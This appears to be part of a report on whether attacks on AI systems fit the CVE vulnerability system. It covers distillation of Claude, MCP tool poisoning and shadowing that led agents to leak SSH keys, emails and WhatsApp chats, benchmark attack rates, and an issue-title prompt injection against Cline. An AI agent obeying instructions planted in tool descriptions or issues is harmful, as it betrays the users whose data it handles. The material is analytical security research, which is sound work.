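Distillation gives an attacker much more than one layer. AI companies also ordinarily use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In October 2024 OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distil its models through its own interface, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). The dispute is about competitors who distil models without permission.

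Three leading American developers disclosed large-scale extraction in February 2026, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter of 12 February, which describes traffic sent through third-party routers to hide its origin. Google complains more generally that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities faster and more cheaply. Of the three, Anthropic has published the most figures.

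| Published | Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12 million in 14 days of July | Not given |

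The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the June ones from Techzine, and the September ones from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The two sets of figures for Alibaba may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and such written reasoning is good training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies partly from data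 attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

In the September allegations, Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' questions to Claude without telling those customers, and that some of the exchanges it saw contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies. If this is true, the customers lost confidentiality because of what the companies they had trusted did, not because of a flaw in Claude.

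TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by the time of publication. Z.ai, which Anthropic accused in October of distilling Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Chinese government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics point out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

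### What governments did

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, backed the companies' allegations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It alleges that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

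Some of its details conflict with model release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train R1, though it may have used it for a later model.

The agencies recommend that AI companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with each other and with cloud providers. None of these measures is a software fix, although CISA is one of the main supporters of the CVE system.

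The US Commerce Department followed with a rule on access to computing power, described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). From 19 November, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule doesn't regulate questions to a chatbot, but it could hinder distillers, who need chips to train a model on the answers they collect. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

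### Why the companies banned accounts instead of releasing a patch

A distiller collects the same answers that other customers pay for. Anthropic's example of a prompt from these campaigns asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A real analyst could send the same prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore has no faulty answer to correct, and a model whose answers were useless for training would probably be useless to customers too.

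The companies rely on legal terms for the same reason. Anthropic's terms of service forbid this use of Claude, and its regional restrictions exclude the companies it accuses, so it can close their accounts without showing that any single request was malicious. But using a fake account to break those terms is an incident, like a break-in with a stolen password. It doesn't show that the product has a vulnerability.

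The CVE rules do address a similar problem, the brute-force denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a service with requests that may each be harmless. CNAs shouldn't count the attack itself as a vulnerability, but rule 4.1.5 lets them count a supplier's failure to implement common defences. By analogy, a model service might have a vulnerability if it set no limits on use, but not just because a determined distiller got past its limits.

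These defences are imperfect in the same way as prompt injection detectors. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February that there was no immediate "silver bullet" (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). In July, Uren doubted that the United States could win the contest over distillation (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

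According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and caps usage or charges for blocked queries when someone persists.

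Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, and its figure covers Claude's reasoning, not its ordinary answers. Tom's Hardware notes that distillers can also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Checking new queries will not stop that.

The classifier also flags some legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic puts the rate below 0.1 percent; at 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The effect on those customers depends on how the provider responds. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that Anthropic announced that a weaker model would answer Fable requests classed as distillation and that users would be told. Techzine describes Fable 5 as deliberately unhelpful to suspected distillers. The US agencies' advice to alter answers subtly would go further, because a legitimate customer could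 pay for degraded answers without knowing it.

Part of the October response does resemble a patch. Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning, so a trick that reveals it bypasses a specific protection. If someone reported such a trick and Anthropic blocked it by changing how accounts handle reasoning data, a CNA could reasonably describe that as a vulnerability and a fix. Companies seem open to such reports, since nine of the ten disclosure policies that mention model extraction accept reports of it. But Anthropic's public reports on distillation focus on who the attackers were and how much they took, and a CVE record has no natural place for either.

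### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more broadly that a model is a set of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. It therefore places vulnerabilities in the frameworks that load models and the applications that expose them, and argues that those products should get the CVEs. NVIDIA publishes both models and frameworks, so this position would exempt its models from CVEs but not its frameworks.

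NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning a CVE number to a flaw in a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, and assigns responsibility for each kind of attack as follows.

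| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|
| Copying weights or behaviour through queries | The service's access control and its overly detailed outputs |
| Recovering training data | The surrounding system, which should monitor queries or add privacy protection |
| Inputs that cause misclassification, and jailbreaks | The application, which fails to detect or limit them |
| Malicious code that runs when a model loads | The framework or the file format |
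| Deliberately poisoned training data | Possibly the weights themselves |

Piao and colleagues describe an opposing, outcome-based view, in which how a failure happened matters less than whether it violated a security property. Under this view, if a command leaks sensitive data, the product has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt.

### A model that works as designed

NVIDIA's first premise is that a model under attack still does what its developers built it to do, which is calculate an output from an input. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database runs a query correctly and the fault is in the application that built it.

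The comparison is sound, but the application still gets a CVE number. Django got one for a flaw in its raster search, although PostgreSQL had worked correctly. So the premise affects which product a record should name, but it is no reason to omit the record. NVIDIA lists exposed logits as a cause of extraction, so by its own reasoning, the 2024 attack could have led to records for OpenAI's and Google's interfaces.

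The line between the model and the application is also less clear than NVIDIA suggests. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that change the model. A developer could split the last layer in two with a non-linear step between them, or add fake dimensions to mislead the attacker. If developers can remove a weakness by changing the model, the weakness is at least partly in the model. For a hosted service, the distinction hardly matters because the customer gets the model and the interface as one product.

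The 2024 attack is easy to classify under the outcome-based view, because someone outside the company obtained secret parameters. Distillation is harder to classify, because the distiller receives only what the supplier chose to sell and the weights remain secret. The supplier loses a commercial advantage but not confidentiality, unless the answers include reasoning it meant to hide. Anthropic argues that distilled models lack safeguards and could help people develop biological weapons. That would be a serious harm, but it would come from the distiller's model, and the CVE definition still requires a weakness or a policy violation in the product that gets the record.

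### A flaw that every model shares

NVIDIA's second premise is that anyone with unrestricted access can extract, mislead or poison any model, so a record for one model would only restate a general fact. This is roughly true of distillation, since another model can learn something from any model that gives useful answers.

Nearly all language models have a last layer that is wider than their hidden dimension, but the 2024 attack, in its published form, worked only on services that let customers set a bias. So only some services were vulnerable, and a CVE record can show that kind of difference.

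Even a problem shared by a whole class of products can get a CVE number, under the rule for functionality that nobody can use securely. The CVE Program also accepts that a technique can become a vulnerability as circumstances change, and cites CVE-2004-2761 as an example. That record covers MD5, an old algorithm for making digital fingerprints of files, which became insecure for every product that relied on it to tell files apart. Nobody could repair MD5, but people could cite the flaw by its CVE number as a reason to stop using it.

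A similar record for distillation would be much less useful. MD5 had replacements, but a company can't switch to a useful language model that is impossible to imitate.

### Who could act on the number

A flaw doesn't need a fix to get a CVE number, so the third premise, that a number for a model would help nobody fix anything, isn't a valid procedural objection.

In practice, NVIDIA is mostly right about hosted models. A customer who learned that Claude can be distilled could do nothing about it, and the suppliers, who could act, already knew.

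The premise is weaker when companies run models themselves. Some take a public model, train a private last layer on their own data and offer the result as a service. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted such a layer. If an open-source program for serving models exposed too much by default, every company using it would need to update it or change a setting, and a CVE record would help them learn of the problem. NVIDIA would presumably agree, because the record would name the serving program, not the model.

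### Backdoored weights

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that someone has deliberately backdoored by adding malicious samples to the training data. Such a backdoor can make an image classifier, for example, mislabel any picture with a hidden mark on it. NVIDIA concedes that a backdoored model may deserve a CVE number because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track, but adds that checks on the origin of data and models will often work better.

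The exception for backdoored models fits the practical argument. Users could check whether their copy matches the affected file and replace it with a clean one, much as Django's users checked their version. But the exception undermines the claim about models that work as designed, because a backdoored model also calculates its output from its parameters exactly as trained. It fails only in the sense that its developers or users didn't want the result, which is also true of a model that reveals something its owner meant to keep secret.

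The word "deliberately" is also hard to justify. Suppose a company publishes a model that accidentally memorised a customer's password and repeats it when asked a certain question. This failure would be reproducible and specific to one file, and the company could release a retrained version without it, yet NVIDIA treats memorisation as a statistical property of models, to be handled in the application. The customer's loss would be the same whether or not anyone had intended the leak, so under the outcome-based view it would be a vulnerability.

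The CVE rules draw yet another line, between products that someone modified to be malicious and code that was malicious from the start. A legitimate model that an attacker poisoned could therefore get a CVE number, but a model that its author built to be malicious probably couldn't. NVIDIA's exception doesn't distinguish between the two, and a user who downloaded either one would need the same warning.

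## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

The model reads a plain-language description of every tool that an MCP server offers. Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in that description or in other metadata, such as the list of arguments. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the malicious text comes from a program that the user chose to connect, which makes it harder to say whose vulnerability it is.

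### What the model reads and what the user approves

Suppose a user connects a server that offers a tool for adding two numbers.

1. The user enters the server in the host's configuration and, in some hosts, approves it.
2. The client requests the list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description, the expected arguments and sometimes annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves.
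3. The host puts this material in the context window, next to the tools of every other connected server.
4. The user asks for something, and the model picks a tool and writes its arguments.
5. The host may ask the user to confirm the call, and the client then sends it to the server.

The model has the tool's description from step 3 onward, so an instruction in it can take effect even if nobody uses the tool. The user has a choice only at steps 1 and 5, and may not see the full description at either step.

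The protocol allows this. A 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation. An application could arguably do both while showing only a tool's name. Model Context Protocol (2025), the version in force when researchers first described tool poisoning, requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. But that rule doesn't cover the description, which is a separate field, and the model can hardly use a tool without reading its description.

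### A calculator that steals keys

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. Invariant, which sells security tools for AI agents, built a server with a tool called "add" and connected it to Cursor, the AI code editor. The tool took two numbers and a "sidenote" as arguments. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files first, copy their contents into the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of addition.

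The agent read Cursor's own MCP configuration file, which often holds passwords for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. It sent both to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and even its extended view hid the stolen key.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. In the malicious tool's description, Invariant wrote that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing, because one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

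A poisoned description can also contain instructions that take effect only when certain text appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could instead be text resembling a password or an account number, which would give the attacker fewer but more valuable conversations.

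### A second server and a trusted WhatsApp connection

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) followed a week later and combined shadowing with a change after approval. The user's agent had a trusted connection to WhatsApp and another to a server offering a "fact of the day", whose description was harmless when the user installed it. From the second launch onwards, the server returned a different description, with instructions for the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and add the user's chat history. According to Invariant, some clients show the description at first but don't notify users when it changes.

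The user still had to confirm each message. The dialog seemed to contain only "Hi", because a long run of spaces had pushed the chat history out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The recipient appeared only as a phone number, which people who rely on their contact list might not recognise as wrong.

The agent never called the malicious server's tool, and the stolen messages went out through WhatsApp itself. Sandboxing that server would therefore have made no difference, since it only supplied a description. The attack did require the agent to have already loaded the chats into its context window.

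Two days later Invariant added a version of the attack that used no malicious server. A stranger sent the user a WhatsApp message that imitated the end of a data record and continued with instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and later leaked the user's contacts. This version was somewhat harder to achieve. Invariant suspects that models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how developers train them.

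Neither post names the model or gives a success rate, so they establish that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

### How often poisoning works

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises MCPTox, a benchmark that tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases. The cases were written from three templates and used 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. The highest attack success rate was 72.8 percent, for an agent using OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3 percent of cases. The remaining cases weren't all successful attacks, since an agent can also ignore a hidden instruction or fail to carry it out.

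Both models are now old, and newer ones resist other kinds of prompt injection much better, so current rates are probably lower. Poisoned descriptions seem to exist outside laboratories. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 open-source MCP servers.

To compare clients, they connected seven of them to a malicious server in November 2025 and tried four attacks. The first was a version of Invariant's file theft. The second used a tool that claimed the highest priority so that it would run before every other tool and log the user's requests. The third made the model write a link that hid its real destination, and the fourth told it to download and run a script. "Partial" means that an attack worked only in part or that the user had some warning.

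| Client | Model | File theft | Logging | Hidden link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
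| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The evidence for this is mixed. Claude Desktop and Claude Code ran the same model but got different results for file theft, so the client makes some difference. But Cursor, which did worst, chose among several models, and the models may have caused some of its failures. The researchers also attribute the three successful defences against file theft to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, not to any check in the client.

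Some of the verdicts are less informative than they look. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the researchers found no such link could appear. Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed", which seems to test obedience to the user as much as to a hidden description. The paper gives one verdict per combination and doesn't report the number of attempts, so an attack that works one time in ten could have been recorded as blocked. It also ranks Cline among the two most secure clients, although Cline failed one test completely and four lower-ranked clients failed none.

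The finding about the clients' own checks is more reliable. Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without examining them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had only partial checks.

### MCPoison: an approval that outlived the command

Cursor's MCP support has also had a flaw that fits the CVE system well. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point call it MCPoison.

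A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers for everyone working on it. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the developer's machine, and the command's arguments. Cursor prompted each developer to approve a new entry once and tied that approval only to the entry's name.

An attacker with edit access to the shared project could therefore add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the entry's name. The next time the colleague opened the project, Cursor would run the new command without asking. In Check Point's demonstration, the new command gave the attacker remote access to the colleague's machine each time the project opened.

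Despite its name, MCPoison isn't tool poisoning, because Cursor ran the command itself. The attack didn't depend on a language model making a mistake, and it worked the same way every time.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and GitHub reserved a CVE number the same day. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Since then, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval request, which Check Point tested independently. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw. The CVE Program's record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), appeared on 1 August and lists all versions below 1.3 as affected, which gave users a version to check and a reason to update.

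The record classifies the flaw as command injection (CWE-78), which covers failure to neutralise special characters in a command. That describes the result better than the error, which was matching approvals by name. The record also rates the severity at 7.2 ("high"), with user interaction set to "none", even though a colleague has to approve the first entry. Setting it to "required" would lower the score to 6.8 ("medium"). But these are arguments about details, and everyone involved could agree on what had gone wrong.

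The repair covers the command that starts a server, not the descriptions the server later sends. A server like Invariant's "fact of the day" can change its description while its configuration entry stays the same, so the new check would presumably miss the change. All four of Huang and colleagues' attacks still worked on Cursor 1.6.45, a later version than the repaired one.

### Server, model, protocol or client?

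Invariant Labs called tool poisoning a critical vulnerability in MCP and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among those susceptible. Neither of its posts mentions a CVE number or a fixed version, and it isn't clear which product a CVE record should name.

The malicious server is the easiest component to blame but the least useful one to give a CVE ID. It does what its author intended, and the CVE Program doesn't count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, though a legitimate server that someone has tampered with may qualify. In a CVE record for the model, it would be hard to say what counts as "affected" or "fixed", as with any other prompt injection.

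For the protocol, the answer under rule 4.2.14 again depends on whether the specification can be used securely. A CNA that is unsure should give each vulnerable product its own number. MCP lets clients show descriptions in full and refuse silent changes, and Invariant recommends both. If those measures are enough, the protocol can be used securely and the clients that omit them are at fault. If they aren't, the case for a single number covering every client is stronger.

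The client has the most control because it determines which descriptions enter the context window, what the user sees and whether an old approval still counts. Huang and colleagues also place the vulnerability in the client, because the manipulation happens there even though the poisoned tool runs on the server.

A client's supplier has one good defence. Under rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs shouldn't treat a "well-documented or commonly-understood" change to the default configuration as a vulnerability when an authorised user made it. Connecting a stranger's server is such a change. On this view, the user installed something malicious, and the client is no more at fault for using it than an operating system is for running a program that its owner downloaded.

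How well that argument works depends on the case.

| Case | What the user approved | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned from the start, description shown in full | The text the model reads | Probably, if the documentation explains the risk |
| Poisoned from the start, description hidden | A tool that adds numbers | Doubtful |
| Description changed after approval | An earlier, harmless text | No, because the server made the change |
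| CVE-2025-54136 | An earlier, harmless command | No, because a colleague made the change |

The second row is the most debatable. The user chose to connect the server, but it is hard to call the consequences commonly understood when the client hid them. In April 2025 few users could have known that a calculator might redirect their email. Many more know now, so a supplier could argue that the exception now applies, but it would be odd for a flaw to stop being a vulnerability because more people know about it when the client still works the same way.

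A tool description that changes after approval closely resembles the Cursor case, because in both the client keeps an approval after the approved thing has changed. But Cursor asked the user about a specific entry and then ran something else, which broke a definite guarantee. A client that shows the description when it asks for approval gives nearly the same guarantee about the text, while one that never shows it gives none. Judging clients only by their guarantees would therefore favour those that show users the least.

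The rules on insecure default settings help avoid that result, since silently accepting a new description seems to count as surprising behaviour that the supplier hasn't properly documented. The CVE Program expanded this guidance in August 2026. It can't apply the change to existing records, but a client that never had a record could still get one.

A flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server, not necessarily the one Invariant used, shows what kind of flaw currently gets a CVE number. Before version 0.2.1, part of the server accepted commands without a password from any program running under the same user account. Such a program could send WhatsApp messages and attach the user's private files. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) gives the severity as 7.7, and INCIBE explicitly includes other MCP servers among the programs that could do this. The flaw let one server send messages through another by calling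 its code directly, and it got a CVE number and a fix. Invariant's server achieved much the same by getting the model to make the call, but that attack has no CVE number or fix.

### Pinning, signing and showing descriptions

With pinning, the client stores a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, and asks for approval again if the text changes. Cursor's fix works similarly for commands. With signing, the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature so the client can check who wrote the description and whether anyone has altered it. The table compares these two measures with displaying the full description.

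| Remedy | Poisoned from the start | Changed after approval | Instruction in a tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | No help | Client asks again | No help |
| Signing | No help if the attacker is the publisher | Helps only if the attacker lacks the publisher's key | No help |
| Full display | Helps if the user reads and understands it | Helps if the client displays it again | No help |

Pinning is the most convincing of the three because it is ordinary code that anyone can test. It would have caught Invariant's switched description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a notification for changes to the list of tools, but the server sends it, and a malicious server can choose not to. The caching in the July 2026 MCP specification isn't a substitute either, since a client can fetch a new list once the old one expires.

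Pinning interrupts users more often because honest developers also rewrite descriptions, and Huang and colleagues warn that people who see many requests start approving them without reading. The same problem limits full display. Even Claude Desktop and Cline, which show every argument of a call, can require users to scroll sideways to read a long one.

Signing would only stop someone who intercepts or replaces an honest publisher's description. An attacker who publishes a server can sign its poisoned description too. Huang and colleagues also suggest scanning descriptions for suspicious words, such as the name of the folder that holds SSH keys. That might have caught the calculator's description, but the WhatsApp description mentioned no files or passwords.

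None of this helps when the instruction arrives in a tool's result, as in Invariant's last experiment. Invariant also recommends stricter limits on data passing between servers, but in its WhatsApp attacks the agent both read the chats and sent them out through WhatsApp, so no private data passed between servers.

A limit on the whole session would cover more. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the protocol's blog, argues that the risk lies in the whole session rather than in any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. It quotes a proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. Once untrusted content has entered a session, the host would block any action that would bring all three together, or ask a person first.

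The labels would have to come from someone other than the server's author, since a malicious author could label the server harmless. The rule would also interrupt ordinary use. A WhatsApp server has all three properties on its own, so once the agent had read a stranger's message, the host would have to ask the user to approve every reply. The approval dialog would also have to show the whole message, which Cursor's didn't.

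## Flawed and malicious packages: mcp-remote, postmark-mcp and Cline

A poisoned tool description does harm only if a model follows it, but malicious code in an MCP server can do harm without the model. Anyone who installs a server is trusting someone else's code, and much of that code comes from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Developers upload numbered versions of a package to npm, and users install one with a single command. A package can include a script that runs during installation with the user's own permissions.

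Three npm packages show how differently the CVE rules treat bad code. mcp-remote was a legitimate program with a bug, postmark-mcp copied its users' emails to its author, and an intruder published one version of Cline.

### mcp-remote: a bug with a number and a fix

In mid-2025 many hosts could connect only to MCP servers on the same machine. The mcp-remote package got around this by running on the user's machine and passing messages to and from a server on the web. Cloudflare and Hugging Face covered it in their guides.

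When a remote server requires users to log in, it sends mcp-remote the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in a browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that on Windows this step went through PowerShell, a command shell that also runs commands embedded in text. A malicious server could include a command in the address, and the user's machine would run it. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs with a crafted address but had less control over what they did.

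The underlying mistake is the same as in Django's SQL injection. The attack worked as soon as mcp-remote connected, whatever the model did. If a user connected to a legitimate server without encryption, an attacker on the same local network could also take over the connection and send the command.

JFrog is a CNA, so it reserved CVE-2025-6514 for the flaw itself on 23 June 2025 and published the record on 9 July. According to JFrog, Glen Maddern, the package's main maintainer, fixed the flaw promptly. The CVE Program's record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected, identifies the input that triggers the flaw and links to the patch. It omits the fixed version, 0.1.16, although the rules recommend including it. JFrog's article does give that version. CISA added an assessment within half an hour and recorded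 no known exploitation.

The severity score is 9.6. It would have been 10.0, but JFrog set user interaction to "required", presumably because the user has to connect to the malicious server. The flaw is still in mcp-remote, because few people would expect a server's login address to run commands on their computer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) also links to a GitHub advisory for the flaw, so users could find it in either catalogue.

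### postmark-mcp: a copy of every email

Postmark sends emails for other companies' software. Its official MCP server, available on GitHub, lets AI assistants send mail through a Postmark account. Postmark says it had never published that server on npm. A developer called phanpak did so without permission, using Postmark's code and the same name, postmark-mcp.

The early versions worked as advertised. According to The Hacker News (2025), phanpak released version 1.0.16 on 17 September 2025 with a new line of code that blind-copied outgoing emails to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, thinks the address's domain belonged to another of the developer's projects.

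In this attack, the model correctly called the server's tool to send an email, and the server then added the hidden recipient. Even if the host had shown the user every argument of the call, the user would have seen only the intended recipient and message. Checking for changed tool descriptions wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because the new line was in the server's code.

The package may not have copied every email, although Koi reports that it did. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, the last release, and the malicious line appears in only one of the package's two tools for sending email. Emails sent with the other tool, which fills in a template, don't seem to have been copied.

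Snyk's dates also show that phanpak had little time to earn users' trust, having published version 1.0.0 on 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. Koi's warning that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it becomes malware therefore doesn't describe this package.

Nobody knows how many people had emails stolen. Koi, which sells a product that blocks malicious packages, counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 percent were in active use, and treated each as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package's removal. Both download figures appear to include clean versions, and one organisation can download a package many times, so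 Koi's estimate could easily be too high.

Koi asked phanpak for an explanation and got no reply, but phanpak deleted the package from npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's public report to 25 September. The supplier seems to have been the attacker, so an embargo would only have allowed more emails to leak. Koi's report to npm was more useful, since a registry can stop new downloads, but copies already on users' machines would keep forwarding emails until someone removed them.

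### Cline: an unanswered report and a stolen token

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. Most users install it as a code editor extension, but a command-line version, Cline CLI, is also available on npm. In December 2025 its developers set up an automated job on GitHub in which Claude read each new issue and drafted a response. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by filing an issue, and Claude could run commands.

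Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from an issue to Cline's users:

1. The attacker files an issue whose title contains instructions, and Claude runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes older entries to make room.
3. The attacker's code replaces the deleted entries with malicious files under the same names.
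4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads those files, which steal the tokens it uses to publish releases.
5. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline with a stolen token.

The first step is a prompt injection much like Comment and Control, but the remaining steps use ordinary techniques. Restricting the direct permissions of the job that read issues wasn't enough to prevent the attack, since that job already had no publishing tokens and couldn't change Cline's code. The tokens for nightly releases could also publish normal releases. On npm, for example, a token is tied to a package, and Cline used the same package for both.

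Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project. Claude ran the code every time, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the job that reads issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
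| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in suspicious ways |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | Someone anonymously tells Khan that they have working Cline tokens |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | Someone publishes Cline CLI 2.3.0 with an old token |

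Khan waited 39 days before publishing, slightly less than CERT/CC's default of 45. Khan's timeline includes no request for help from a coordinator, who might have got Cline's attention. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

Cline's statement of 11 February was wrong. The company explains in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) that staff had deleted the wrong npm token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. The page didn't display the exposed one. Khan had also told Cline that someone claimed to have working tokens, and Cline could have tested the old one directly.

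Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous release only in an installation script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent the user hadn't asked for. The editor extensions weren't affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports StepSecurity's count of about 4,000 downloads and quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. But whoever had the token could have put almost anything in the script.

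### How firmly the flaw is tied to the release

The prompt injection has not been proven to have caused the unauthorised release, though many accounts treat it as the proven cause. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan published it. That can't be literally true, because Cline had removed the vulnerable job on 9 February. If the attacker used this route, they probably took the token before the job was removed and kept it.

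There is reasonable evidence that someone attacked Cline before Khan's post. The failures in the nightly release job matched traces left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and published. That job had access to the npm token, and its last suspicious failure was six days before the post. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* argues that someone found Khan's test code before the post and used it against Cline. If so, the post didn't cause the theft, although the public test code may have made it easier.

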